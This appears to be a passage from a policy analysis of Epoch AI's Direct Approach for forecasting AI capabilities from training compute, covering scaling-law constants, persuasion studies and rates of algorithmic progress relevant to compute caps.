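N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and Barnett and Besiroglu take it to be the entropy of the text. On that assumption, the other two terms add up to the divergence.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more data. For the best choice, the two terms shrink at the same rate as the budget C grows, with an exponent of αβ / (α + β). Putting in the constants gives:

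Reducible loss ≈ 1,070 × C^−0.154

Ten times more compute therefore removes only about 30% of the remaining divergence. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to test their findings. Its training took about 6×10^23 FLOP, which gives a reducible loss of about 0.24. An ideal judge would need seven tokens to distinguish Chinchilla's text from human text. A person with a slowdown of 53 would need nearly 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

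### The published inputs and the result

The remaining inputs are how slow human judges are and how large k must be for a model to be transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch for estimates and averaged them. For the slowdown, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 9.85 and 289. For k, they are 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. Both distributions are lognormal, so their medians are about 53 and 21,000 tokens.

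Epoch AI wanted k to reflect when a model can automate science, so it anchored k to the length of a typical scientific manuscript, about 5,600 tokens. At the median k, a model must pass as a scientist for the length of nearly four papers. With both inputs at their medians, the divergence has to fall to about 0.0045, which takes about 10^35 FLOP.

In the forum post *a proposed method for forecasting ai*, Barnett put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound. He reached these figures by judging how long a passage Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently, picking a slowdown to match, and extrapolating to the length of a manuscript. He also wrote that the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

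Barnett and Besiroglu describe the distribution as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people so closely that an expert can't tell the difference. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models that predict the next token remain the dominant approach. Epoch AI's online version of the model moves every estimate towards 10^25 FLOP by two-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32. The size of that adjustment is a judgement and doesn't follow from the scaling law or the theory of sequential tests.

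### Sensitivity to k and to the judge

Because compute removes divergence so slowly, small changes in the inputs cause very large changes in the result. Solving the formulas for compute gives:

C ≈ (1,070 × k / (1.76 × slowdown))^6.5

Raising k tenfold, for example from one manuscript to ten, therefore multiplies the required compute by about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Raising the slowdown tenfold divides it by the same factor. The relationship between compute and k is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, although Barnett and Besiroglu call it linear.

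Epoch's middle 70% for k covers a 45-fold range, which translates to nearly 11 orders of magnitude of compute. The 29-fold range for the slowdown translates to between 9 and 10. If the two are independent, the middle 70% of the combined distribution runs from about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP and the middle 95% spans about 27 orders of magnitude, even with the scaling law held fixed. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Bio Anchors for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own is no narrower. However, they have a better argument that experiments could narrow their range.

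Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) shows how changing the assumptions in Epoch's interactive model shifts its forecast dates. The median arrival of transformative AI was 2033. Raising the range for k tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076.

It is odd that a quantity supposed to describe a task depends on the judge. If judges trained themselves to spot machine text and their slowdown fell from 53 to 10, the estimated compute would rise by almost five orders of magnitude, though neither the task nor the model had changed. An easily fooled judge is a bigger problem for a compute cap, because it makes k look large and the required compute look small.

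Cotra's effective horizon length also measures length, but it enters her formula as a multiplier, so an example ten times longer requires ten times more compute. A tenfold error in k multiplies the compute estimate by a factor about 300,000 times larger.

Time horizons lengthen much faster with compute than k does. At the growth rates that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, doubling a model's time horizon takes about five times as much training compute, while doubling its k-performance takes about 90 times as much. A model can finish a long task without passing for a person. The difference in growth rates fits Barnett and Besiroglu's description of their estimate as an upper bound, but it also suggests that the bound becomes looser as tasks get longer.

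### The refitted constants

The 6.5 depends on α and β, which Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated incorrectly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from a chart by reading each point's position and colour. They excluded five outliers, fitted the same formula to the rest, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

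One reason for the difference was rounding. The original paper's source file gives β more precisely as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other reason was a mistake in fitting, which one of the lead authors confirmed. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, so their software stopped before it reached the best fit. This mistake also explains their implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs when they had probably done fewer than 500.

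The refit resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. The published constants implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other methods. The new constants also give about 20.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives another set of constants, from a different collection of web text, with α and β forced to be equal. The table shows the effect of each set on the Direct Approach.

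| Constants | α | β | Exponent on compute | Orders of magnitude of compute for ten times more k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 6.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 5.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers included | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.196 | 5.1 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 5.7 |

The refit changes the level of the estimate as well as its sensitivity. With a slowdown of 53, the two main sets of constants give these values for the tokens a person would have to read:

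| Training compute (FLOP) | k with the original constants | k with the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 10^30 | 3,500 | 7,700 |
| 10^35 | 21,000 | 60,000 |
| 10^40 | 120,000 | 470,000 |

At Epoch's median inputs, the requirement falls from about 10^35 to between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP. Convergence Analysis made the same substitution in Epoch's own code, and the median fell from 10^36 to 10^34. Those medians are higher, possibly because the code draws its inputs from whole distributions and may correct for transformative AI not having arrived yet. In both cases the requirement falls by about two orders of magnitude, as a result of correcting a fitting error in a paper that developers had relied on for two years.

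(Epoch AI's online description of its model has a separate slip. It prints A as 306 where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. Using 306 would roughly halve the compute, which is negligible here.)

### How far the scaling law reaches

Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments used budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. Epoch's median requirement is more than 13 orders of magnitude above the top of that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested shorter extrapolations. The formula described the original data well when fitted to all of it, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its errors in predicting larger ones grew with the gap in compute.

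Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that the relationship between compute and loss is slightly curved, so small models and large ones give different projections. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, the training setup and the fitting method could lead to significantly different conclusions.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring in that it confirms the advice about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. But the Direct Approach depends on the loss itself, and a formula can give the best division while being wrong about how much divergence remains.

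Uncertainty about E, the entropy of text, is a more basic difficulty. At Epoch's medians, a transformative model's loss has to come within 0.0045 of E. The two fits' estimates of E differ by 0.12, and Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for theirs, nearly seven times the required 0.0045.

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that E is only the lowest loss that one type of network can reach on one collection of data, not the entropy of text. Barnett agreed that the two can differ. He said E should approach the entropy if the networks are flexible enough, but that real ones probably wouldn't get there, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the true entropy were 0.03 below E, the divergence could never fall below 0.03. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would then identify the model after about 3,100 tokens, less than one scientific paper,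 however much compute was used to train it. The method would give no finite answer for most of Epoch's range of k.

The same commenter objected that language models already predict the next token better than people do, so their loss can't measure human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that the method compares the model's writing with a person's, not its predictions with theirs, and that a model can beat people at predicting the next token long before it can write a convincing paper.

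Another commenter questioned whether the length of the finished text is the right value for k. The equation for a physical law is very short, but finding it takes a long chain of thought that never appears on the page. If k has to cover that thinking too, it would be larger than the length of a paper, and each tenfold increase in k would add another five or six orders of magnitude to the compute estimate.

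### Sempere's review

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere found the approach elegant, wondered why earlier forecasting projects hadn't thought of it, and recommended publishing the paper. He accepted that being indistinguishable from an expert is enough for competence, and he expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue to hold. He noted that a formula with four adjustable constants, plus E and a free choice of shape, can fit a lot of data without being right. The refit a year later supported his worry about the constants, though it kept the formula's shape.

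He also argued that a fixed slowdown makes little sense for a skilled judge, because a person who knew their slowdown factor could correct for it and update faster. He thought it more likely that people have an error rate and sometimes read a clue as pointing the wrong way. Such a judge might quickly reach the wrong verdict, which a slowdown factor can't represent.

He also questioned the assumption that a judge's confidence is close to the threshold when they stop. An image generator might be nearly perfect but occasionally draw a hand with the wrong number of fingers. Suppose one token in 10,000 gives the model away and carries ten times the evidence needed for 90% confidence, while all the others are flawless. The formula spreads that evidence evenly over all the tokens and so predicts a verdict after about 800, but the judge would have to read about 10,000 on average to find the giveaway.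 In this case the formula understates k and so overstates the compute.

Sempere was least sure about ergodicity, and suspected that texts containing new scientific discoveries might break the assumption because they differ from everything written before. One of Barnett's commenters raised a related problem, that much of what people write depends on events outside the text, which a model can't observe. The commenter expected this to make the method's estimates too early. They also thought it was a reason for code and mathematics to advance faster than other fields, because a model can easily act there and observe the result. The same would be true of attacks on practice computers.

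Sempere's main suggestion was to state more plainly that the output is a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The forecast depends on scaling laws continuing and on the other assumptions not adding much error.

### The proposed experiments

Barnett and Besiroglu regard testability as the main advantage of their method over Bio Anchors, and they proposed two ways to test it. To measure the slowdown, experimenters would ask volunteers to read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would reward the volunteers for speed and for being right about nine times in ten. The slowdown is the number of words the volunteers needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different kinds of text would show whether the slowdown is constant, as the formula requires.

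There doesn't appear to be a published measurement of this kind. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had no reliable data on trained judges and called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input in its model. Liu points out that the ideal judge's score depends on how likely a human was to write each phrase, which nobody can calculate for a phrase that has never appeared before. He suggests having people tell two language models apart instead, because the experimenters could then compute both probabilities exactly. But this would measure how well people distinguish two machines, and they may be better or worse at distinguishing a machine from an expert.

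Liu also made a rough estimate of the slowdown from Human or Not?, an online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies that they extracted 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token. The Chinchilla law gives GPT-4 a divergence of 0.14, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14. With the refitted constants, the divergence is about 0.08 and the slowdown would be between 3 and 8.

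This is weak evidence, because the game used several models, the players were untrained, and they could question their partner instead of just reading. But Liu's whole range is well below Epoch's median of 53. With a slowdown of 10 and the other inputs unchanged, the requirement would be about 10^40 FLOP with the original constants and between 10^36 and 10^37 with the refitted ones. Liu concluded that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global economic output, and that the first AI to match human scientists would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

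The second test would use the method to estimate the compute needed for human-level play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the estimates with the compute developers used. Barnett and Besiroglu reported no results from it, and wrote in 2023 that nobody had tested their method empirically. The comparison could refute the upper bound if developers had needed more compute than estimated. It would be weaker evidence that an estimate is close, because the strongest Go programs learned mostly by playing against themselves and didn't have to resemble human players.

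## Applying the Direct Approach to a dangerous task

Barnett and Besiroglu describe their method as task-agnostic, meaning that in theory it can forecast performance on any task in which a model produces its output token by token. Barnett makes the same claim in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, his forum post introducing the method. To apply the method to a dangerous task, a forecaster would need text showing people doing the task well, a scaling law for a model's loss on that text, a value of k and a slowdown factor for the judge. The forecaster would also have to assume that a model is competent once its output passes for an expert's.

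### Finding text to imitate

The loss in the Direct Approach measures how much a model's writing differs from that of a particular group of people, so the forecaster has to choose the group. Programming is an easy case because so much code is online. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model has learned to program, at least in a functional sense, if it can write long, new code bases that match those on the code-sharing site GitHub in all relevant respects, including whether the code compiles.

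For a computer intrusion, the equivalent would be complete records of what skilled attackers typed and what the computers returned. Attackers have little reason to publish such records. Security firms publish reports after an attack, but these mostly describe the steps that worked. A model that matched these reports perfectly would have learned to write them, but not necessarily to carry out an intrusion.

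For uplift, the model would have to imitate a teacher, so the right text would be conversations in which experts help novices. Deception is harder still, because successful lies look like honest statements and nobody can pick them out of a body of text to measure a model's loss on them. A protein model has no human writer to imitate. Its loss measures how well it matches the proteins that natural selection has kept, but a threshold might concern a protein unlike any of them.

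Even where suitable text exists, the published scaling law comes from different text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on general internet data, so the divergence in the formula measures how far a model's text is from the average web author's, mistakes included, whereas k-performance is defined relative to a human expert. One reader of Barnett's post objected that loss differs between domains and that scaling laws probably do too. Barnett replied that he would love to use scaling data for scientific text but had none.

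### Rare skills in an average loss

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a small field hardly affects it. If a field makes up a share e of the text, and the model's excess loss there (its divergence from the people who write about the field) is d, the field adds e × d to the overall average excess loss.

If a field accounts for one token in 100,000, e is 10^-5. If d is 1 nat, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, the model is poor in that field, since an ideal judge would identify it after about two tokens. But the field adds only 0.00001 to the total. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the total is about 0.1 at 10^25 FLOP, so the field accounts for one part in 10,000.

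If the model learned the field perfectly, the total would fall from 0.1 to 0.09999. About 0.06% more training compute would lower the total by the same amount. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for the entropy of text is 3,000 times larger than this change, so nobody could tell from the average loss whether the model had learned the field.

Dilution also weakens the guarantee that a low loss is supposed to provide. At Epoch's median inputs, a transformative model needs a total divergence of 0.0045. A model that met this condition could still have an excess loss of 1 nat in the rare field, which would contribute only 0.2% of that total. A judge would be unlikely to notice, because if each document covers a single subject, about one document in 100,000 concerns the field, and a judge who reads the length of four scientific papers will almost never see one.

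We could be sure that the divergence within the field was below 0.0045 only if the overall divergence were below 4.5×10^-8, because in the worst case all the remaining divergence lies in the field. Cutting the overall divergence by a factor of 100,000 multiplies the required compute by about 10^28 with the refitted constants and by more than 10^32 with the original ones. The worst case is unlikely, since a model learns many subjects together, but the average loss doesn't rule out something close to it. Another reader of Barnett's post suggested that developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can find, so the data they add from now on may have little to do with science. The overall loss could then keep falling while scientific ability stayed the same.

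Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a model may learn some patterns, such as addition, while it still fits its training text poorly overall. A rare dangerous skill could therefore appear well before the total loss suggests, not only well after.

### A scaling law for one field

A forecaster could avoid dilution by measuring the loss of several models on text from the field and fitting a curve to those measurements alone. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this, writing that one could in theory fit a power law to any task.

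Some evidence suggests that such a curve would be orderly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they recorded the log probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which is the negative of the loss on that answer. On ARC Challenge, their main example, this log probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions.

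The curve would still describe only models trained on the field's text in its ordinary proportion. A developer who wanted the skill could train an existing model further on that text. Meta's Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If one token in 100,000 belonged to the field, that would be 150 million tokens, and a model with 70 billion parameters could train on all of them using about 6×10^19 FLOP. The developer might greatly lower the loss on the field while adding only a hundred-thousandth to the total training compute. Onset compute depends on how hard someone tries to bring out a capability, and a curve fitted to general models does not account for that effort.

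Even with a good forecast of the loss, we would still have to predict ability from it. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of the other listed answers, as a benchmark does, results on only about 40% of the same questions still correlated strongly with compute. The share fell further when they counted only whether the answer the model rated most probable was right. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

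They trace most of this to changes in the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, more training might double the probability of the correct answer from 3% to 6% but raise that of one wrong answer from 2% to 8%. The loss improves, but the model now gets the question wrong. Barnett anticipated this problem in his post, calling his interpretation of the loss "somewhat dubious" and acknowledging that forecasters may need benchmark results instead.

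### What loss and compute predict about specific abilities

Researchers have argued about how to predict ability from scale since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, nobody can predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Other researchers replied that some of the jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring or from testing too few models.

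Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This supports using loss as the central quantity in the Direct Approach, at least for models that share their training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and design.

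On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. On the exam questions, this was true even under scoring rules that give partial credit. A forecaster who had only the weaker models would have had only chance-level scores to extrapolate from on these four datasets. The 2.2 figure can't be applied to other models, because the loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that gradual measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

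Scores on other benchmarks may predict performance on a dangerous task better than loss or compute does. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. Three measures, each a combination of the benchmark scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation between the models. Within a family, the main measure rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families scored higher on it than others with the same compute.

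They then tried to predict stronger models' scores from weaker models' scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the tasks without arithmetic, they fitted a curve to 47 models trained with at most 8.4×10^22 FLOP and tested it on 30 larger ones. The combined measures often predicted where performance would start to rise sharply, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Training compute predicted this much less accurately, probably because the model families differ in efficiency. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from models that did much worse. Programming scores had a large weight in both predictions.

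Ruan and colleagues also convert ability back into compute by calculating how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. The result is close to an onset estimate because it is tied to specific algorithms. A forecaster could use the method for cyber capabilities, which have scored benchmarks and depend partly on programming. It would be less useful for uplift, which has to be measured in trials with people. It also needs at least a few models that do better than chance, and it predicts a future model's ability only from that model's other scores, which the forecaster would have to predict first. The tests covered models released up to 2024, which relied less than later models on the reinforcement learning discussed below.

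### Choosing k for actions and short answers

In Barnett's post, the right k for a task is the length over which the task's most complex reasoning should emerge. He applies this to scientific research by treating all of it as writing papers, since he sees a good paper as the result of a process that includes the hypotheses and experiments.

An intrusion doesn't produce a document of that kind, because the commands are short and most of the thinking happens between them. A forecaster could count commands instead of tokens, as Barnett and Besiroglu count moves in their chess example. But the Chinchilla constants describe the loss per token of web text, so putting a number of commands into the formula would give a meaningless result. The forecaster would need a scaling law for commands, which requires the missing records of attackers at work.

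The problem is clearest with short answers. The two prime factors of a 40-digit number fit into about 15 tokens. With k at 15 and a slowdown of 53, the formula gives a few times 10^14 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under a second. That is enough compute to produce 15 tokens that a casual reader might take for human writing, but far too little to factor the number. If some harm depended on one short correct answer, k would have to cover the reasoning behind it, which people seldom write down. Guessing that the reasoning is a hundred times longer than the answer raises the estimate by 11 to 13 orders of magnitude.

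Actions also differ from text in that mistakes can often be corrected. A judge treats every odd phrase as evidence against the model, and the evidence accumulates. Someone who mistypes a command usually sees an error message and tries again. A model that corrected its mistakes could finish a long task even if a judge would have identified it in the first few minutes, so the length of the task overstates the k the model needs.

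One of Barnett's readers thought that text might not be enough to teach a model human-level reasoning, because most science requires observing the world, and that training on data that is enough might follow a different scaling law. Barnett agreed, and said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, which might not have a large effect on the world by itself. A legal threshold for a dangerous capability depends on the effect a model has on the world.

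### Experts as judges

Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be as strong as the forecaster likes, with tools and unlimited time. An ideal judge has a slowdown of 1, and using that value instead of Epoch's median of 53 raises the required compute by 10 or 11 orders of magnitude.

Epoch's figure is for judges of general text. An expert in a narrow field may pay little attention to style but notice factual errors that others miss. Suppose that 90% of a model's divergence on the field's text lies in its style and 10% in its errors. An expert who notices every error and ignores the style uses a tenth of the evidence, so the slowdown is 10. If further training removed the errors but left the style unchanged, the expert would have nothing left to notice and the slowdown would become infinite, while a judge who went by style alone would still find the model easy to spot. The formula needs a constant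 slowdown, but here the slowdown depends on both the judge and what the model gets wrong.

People without expertise may miss errors altogether. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled human persuaders try to change people's minds about British political issues. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

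The danger of a set of instructions depends on whether they work, regardless of style, so the best judge would check the result, for example by running the code. This is an ordinary capability test, and a forecaster who can run one doesn't need to measure how closely a model resembles an expert.

### Competence without resemblance

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that a model can be competent without resembling a person. How much this matters depends on how competent a model can become before it resembles one. Researchers have measured both competence and resemblance for persuasion, a dangerous capability.

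The 2026 experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for preparation and for good results. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters moved them 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

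The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Anyone who knew how debaters write could have identified the AI from a single reply, so its k-performance would have been very low even though it was outperforming the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI's replies to roughly the speed and length of the debaters'. Listeners rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The researchers attribute the original advantage mainly to the amount of information in the longer replies, which contained about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. When they contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to about 2 points, but the human persuaders'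 effect was too small to detect.

In this case, greater resemblance to an expert went with worse performance. A model trained to imitate a debater perfectly would at best persuade as well as that debater. The Direct Approach therefore gives neither an estimate nor an upper bound for the compute needed to persuade better than any debater, or to do anything else better than every human expert.

### Training that bypasses the text loss

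Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting human text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a solved problem or a program that passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without a matching fall in its text loss, which may even rise as the model's output becomes less like human writing. The Direct Approach predicts text loss from compute and ability from text loss, so it doesn't capture this kind of improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* links the multi-step skills of newer reasoning models to large-scale reinforcement learning and to searching for answers while the model is in use.

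Research on persuasion shows that methods applied after pretraining can have a large effect, though the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning on its own. In the earliest of three studies, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people political messages written by 24 models of very different sizes. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models at least ten times smaller. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which smaller models can also learn to do.

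Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a different result for conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models. Persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and by 1.8 points among models that the researchers had trained the same way after pretraining. Among models that kept their developers' own later training, the estimate was 0.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

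Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness even though their training compute was thought to be the same, about 4×10^25 FLOP. The August 2024 version moved people's opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the researchers put the difference at 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining that much from scale alone would take about 160 times more compute. If a law had defined dangerous persuasion as 10 points, only the March 2025 version would have crossed the threshold.

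In one method, they left the persuading model unchanged and trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the second model chose the best. This raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and about 7.5×10^23 FLOP of pretraining from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times the compute. The Llama model's loss on text stayed exactly the same because its parameters had not changed.

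### The direction of the bound

Because Barnett and Besiroglu estimate an upper bound, a model trained with less compute than their estimate may have the ability in question. Someone setting a compute cap instead needs a level below which the ability is unlikely.

Turning the bound into a probability distribution doesn't solve this. Suppose the Direct Approach gives a 5% chance that the bound for some task lies below 10^25 FLOP. Since the onset can't be higher than the bound, the chance that the onset lies below 10^25 FLOP is at least 5%, but it could be 90%. A treaty drafter who set a cap at 10^25 FLOP, expecting a 5% risk, could therefore be accepting a much higher one.

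A low average loss also doesn't guarantee ability in a small field, so an estimate based on a scaling law for general text may not be an upper bound on the training compute needed for a rare skill.

For a common skill, the bound can at least show that a cap on training compute is too high to keep models from acquiring it. In the 2026 experiments, debaters replied a median of six times, and six replies came to about 320 words, or roughly 430 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, the formula gives a bound of 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, depending on the constants, for training a model that could pass for a debater over that length. The calculation uses a scaling law for general web text, and a slowdown of 10 would raise the result by about four to five orders of magnitude.

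The small Llama model, trained with about 7.5×10^23 FLOP, provides a rough check. With the help of the second model, it moved people by about 9 points, while the elite debaters moved them by 8.3. These figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different studies with different issues and control groups. If they are approximately right, the ban at 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would still allow a model as persuasive as a champion debater, and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would allow one trained with about a thousand times as much compute as the small Llama model.

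## Adjusting for better algorithms

Every estimate from the two models depends on the algorithms of a particular year. Cotra estimated compute requirements for 2020 methods, and Barnett and Besiroglu based theirs on a 2022 scaling law, but a cap limits the FLOP a developer uses today. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so anyone comparing an old estimate with a cap has to lower the estimate first.

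The conversion is a division. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years:

Requirement now = original requirement / r^t

Small errors in r grow quickly because t is an exponent. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, using twice the true rate makes the estimated requirement 64 times too low. The rate also has to apply to the capability in question, since a better way of learning web text may do little for a laboratory skill.

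### The rates that Cotra assumed

Cotra gave each hypothesis its own rate, along with a limit on how far better algorithms could ever reduce it.

| Hypothesis | Time for the requirement to halve | Total room for improvement | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | About 2 OOM | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | About 2 OOM | 3×10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | About 3 OOM | 3×10^30 |
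| Medium horizon | 2 years | About 3 OOM | 3×10^31 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | About 4 OOM | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | About 5 OOM | 10^36 |

Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 network's performance. The newest needed about 44 times less compute, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. She also consulted Christiano, who thought a 2013 survey of six other fields implied a halving every 13 to 36 months.

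She then slowed these rates down, because the studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups of researchers could work on directly. No transformative model existed for researchers to work on in this way, and progress towards one might depend on several separate problems such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model, and she expected many readers to change her numbers.

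Her reasons for caution are weaker for some dangerous capabilities. Developers can score a model on breaking into practice computers and work directly on improving that score, so the 16-month halving time she started from may suit cyber capabilities better than the three years she settled on. It is harder to score how well a model helps a novice in a laboratory, so her slower rates are easier to defend there.

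Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a rate of algorithmic progress taken from computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5-fold) a year. A "domain transfer multiplier" can adjust that rate for other fields. Four years at the unadjusted rate would lower the median compute requirement from about 10^35 to about 2.5×10^33 FLOP.

### What researchers have measured

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell nearly threefold each year. They looked only at pre-training, so their rate suits the Direct Approach, which also depends on how well a model predicts text.

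Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured abilities instead. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, they used a statistical model to place AI systems on one scale, even if the systems had taken different tests. They used 12 Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. They estimated that the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold each year, with estimates for different model families ranging from twofold to 50-fold.

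MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Its author grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest training compute that had reached each score. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

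Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match a capability that already exists. Progress at the frontier is how much further a developer could get with the same compute by using better algorithms. It is harder to measure because nobody trains enormous models with old methods for comparison. Catch-up can be faster because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took about 3% of the compute used to train that model. Someone has to train the large model first, though, so distillation doesn't lower the compute at which a capability can first appear.

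Here is what each rate does to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP between 2020 and 2026:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Source | Total fall over six years | Short-horizon median in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (halving every 3 years) | Cotra's assumption | 4 | 2.5×10^30 |
| 1.7-fold (halving every 16 months) | Cotra's main evidence | 23 | 4×10^29 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 729 | 1.4×10^28 |
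| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 47,000 | 2×10^26 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 17 million | 6×10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 47 billion | 2×10^20 |

The results span ten orders of magnitude. At all four rates of threefold or more, algorithmic progress has already exceeded the two orders of magnitude that Cotra thought possible for this hypothesis.

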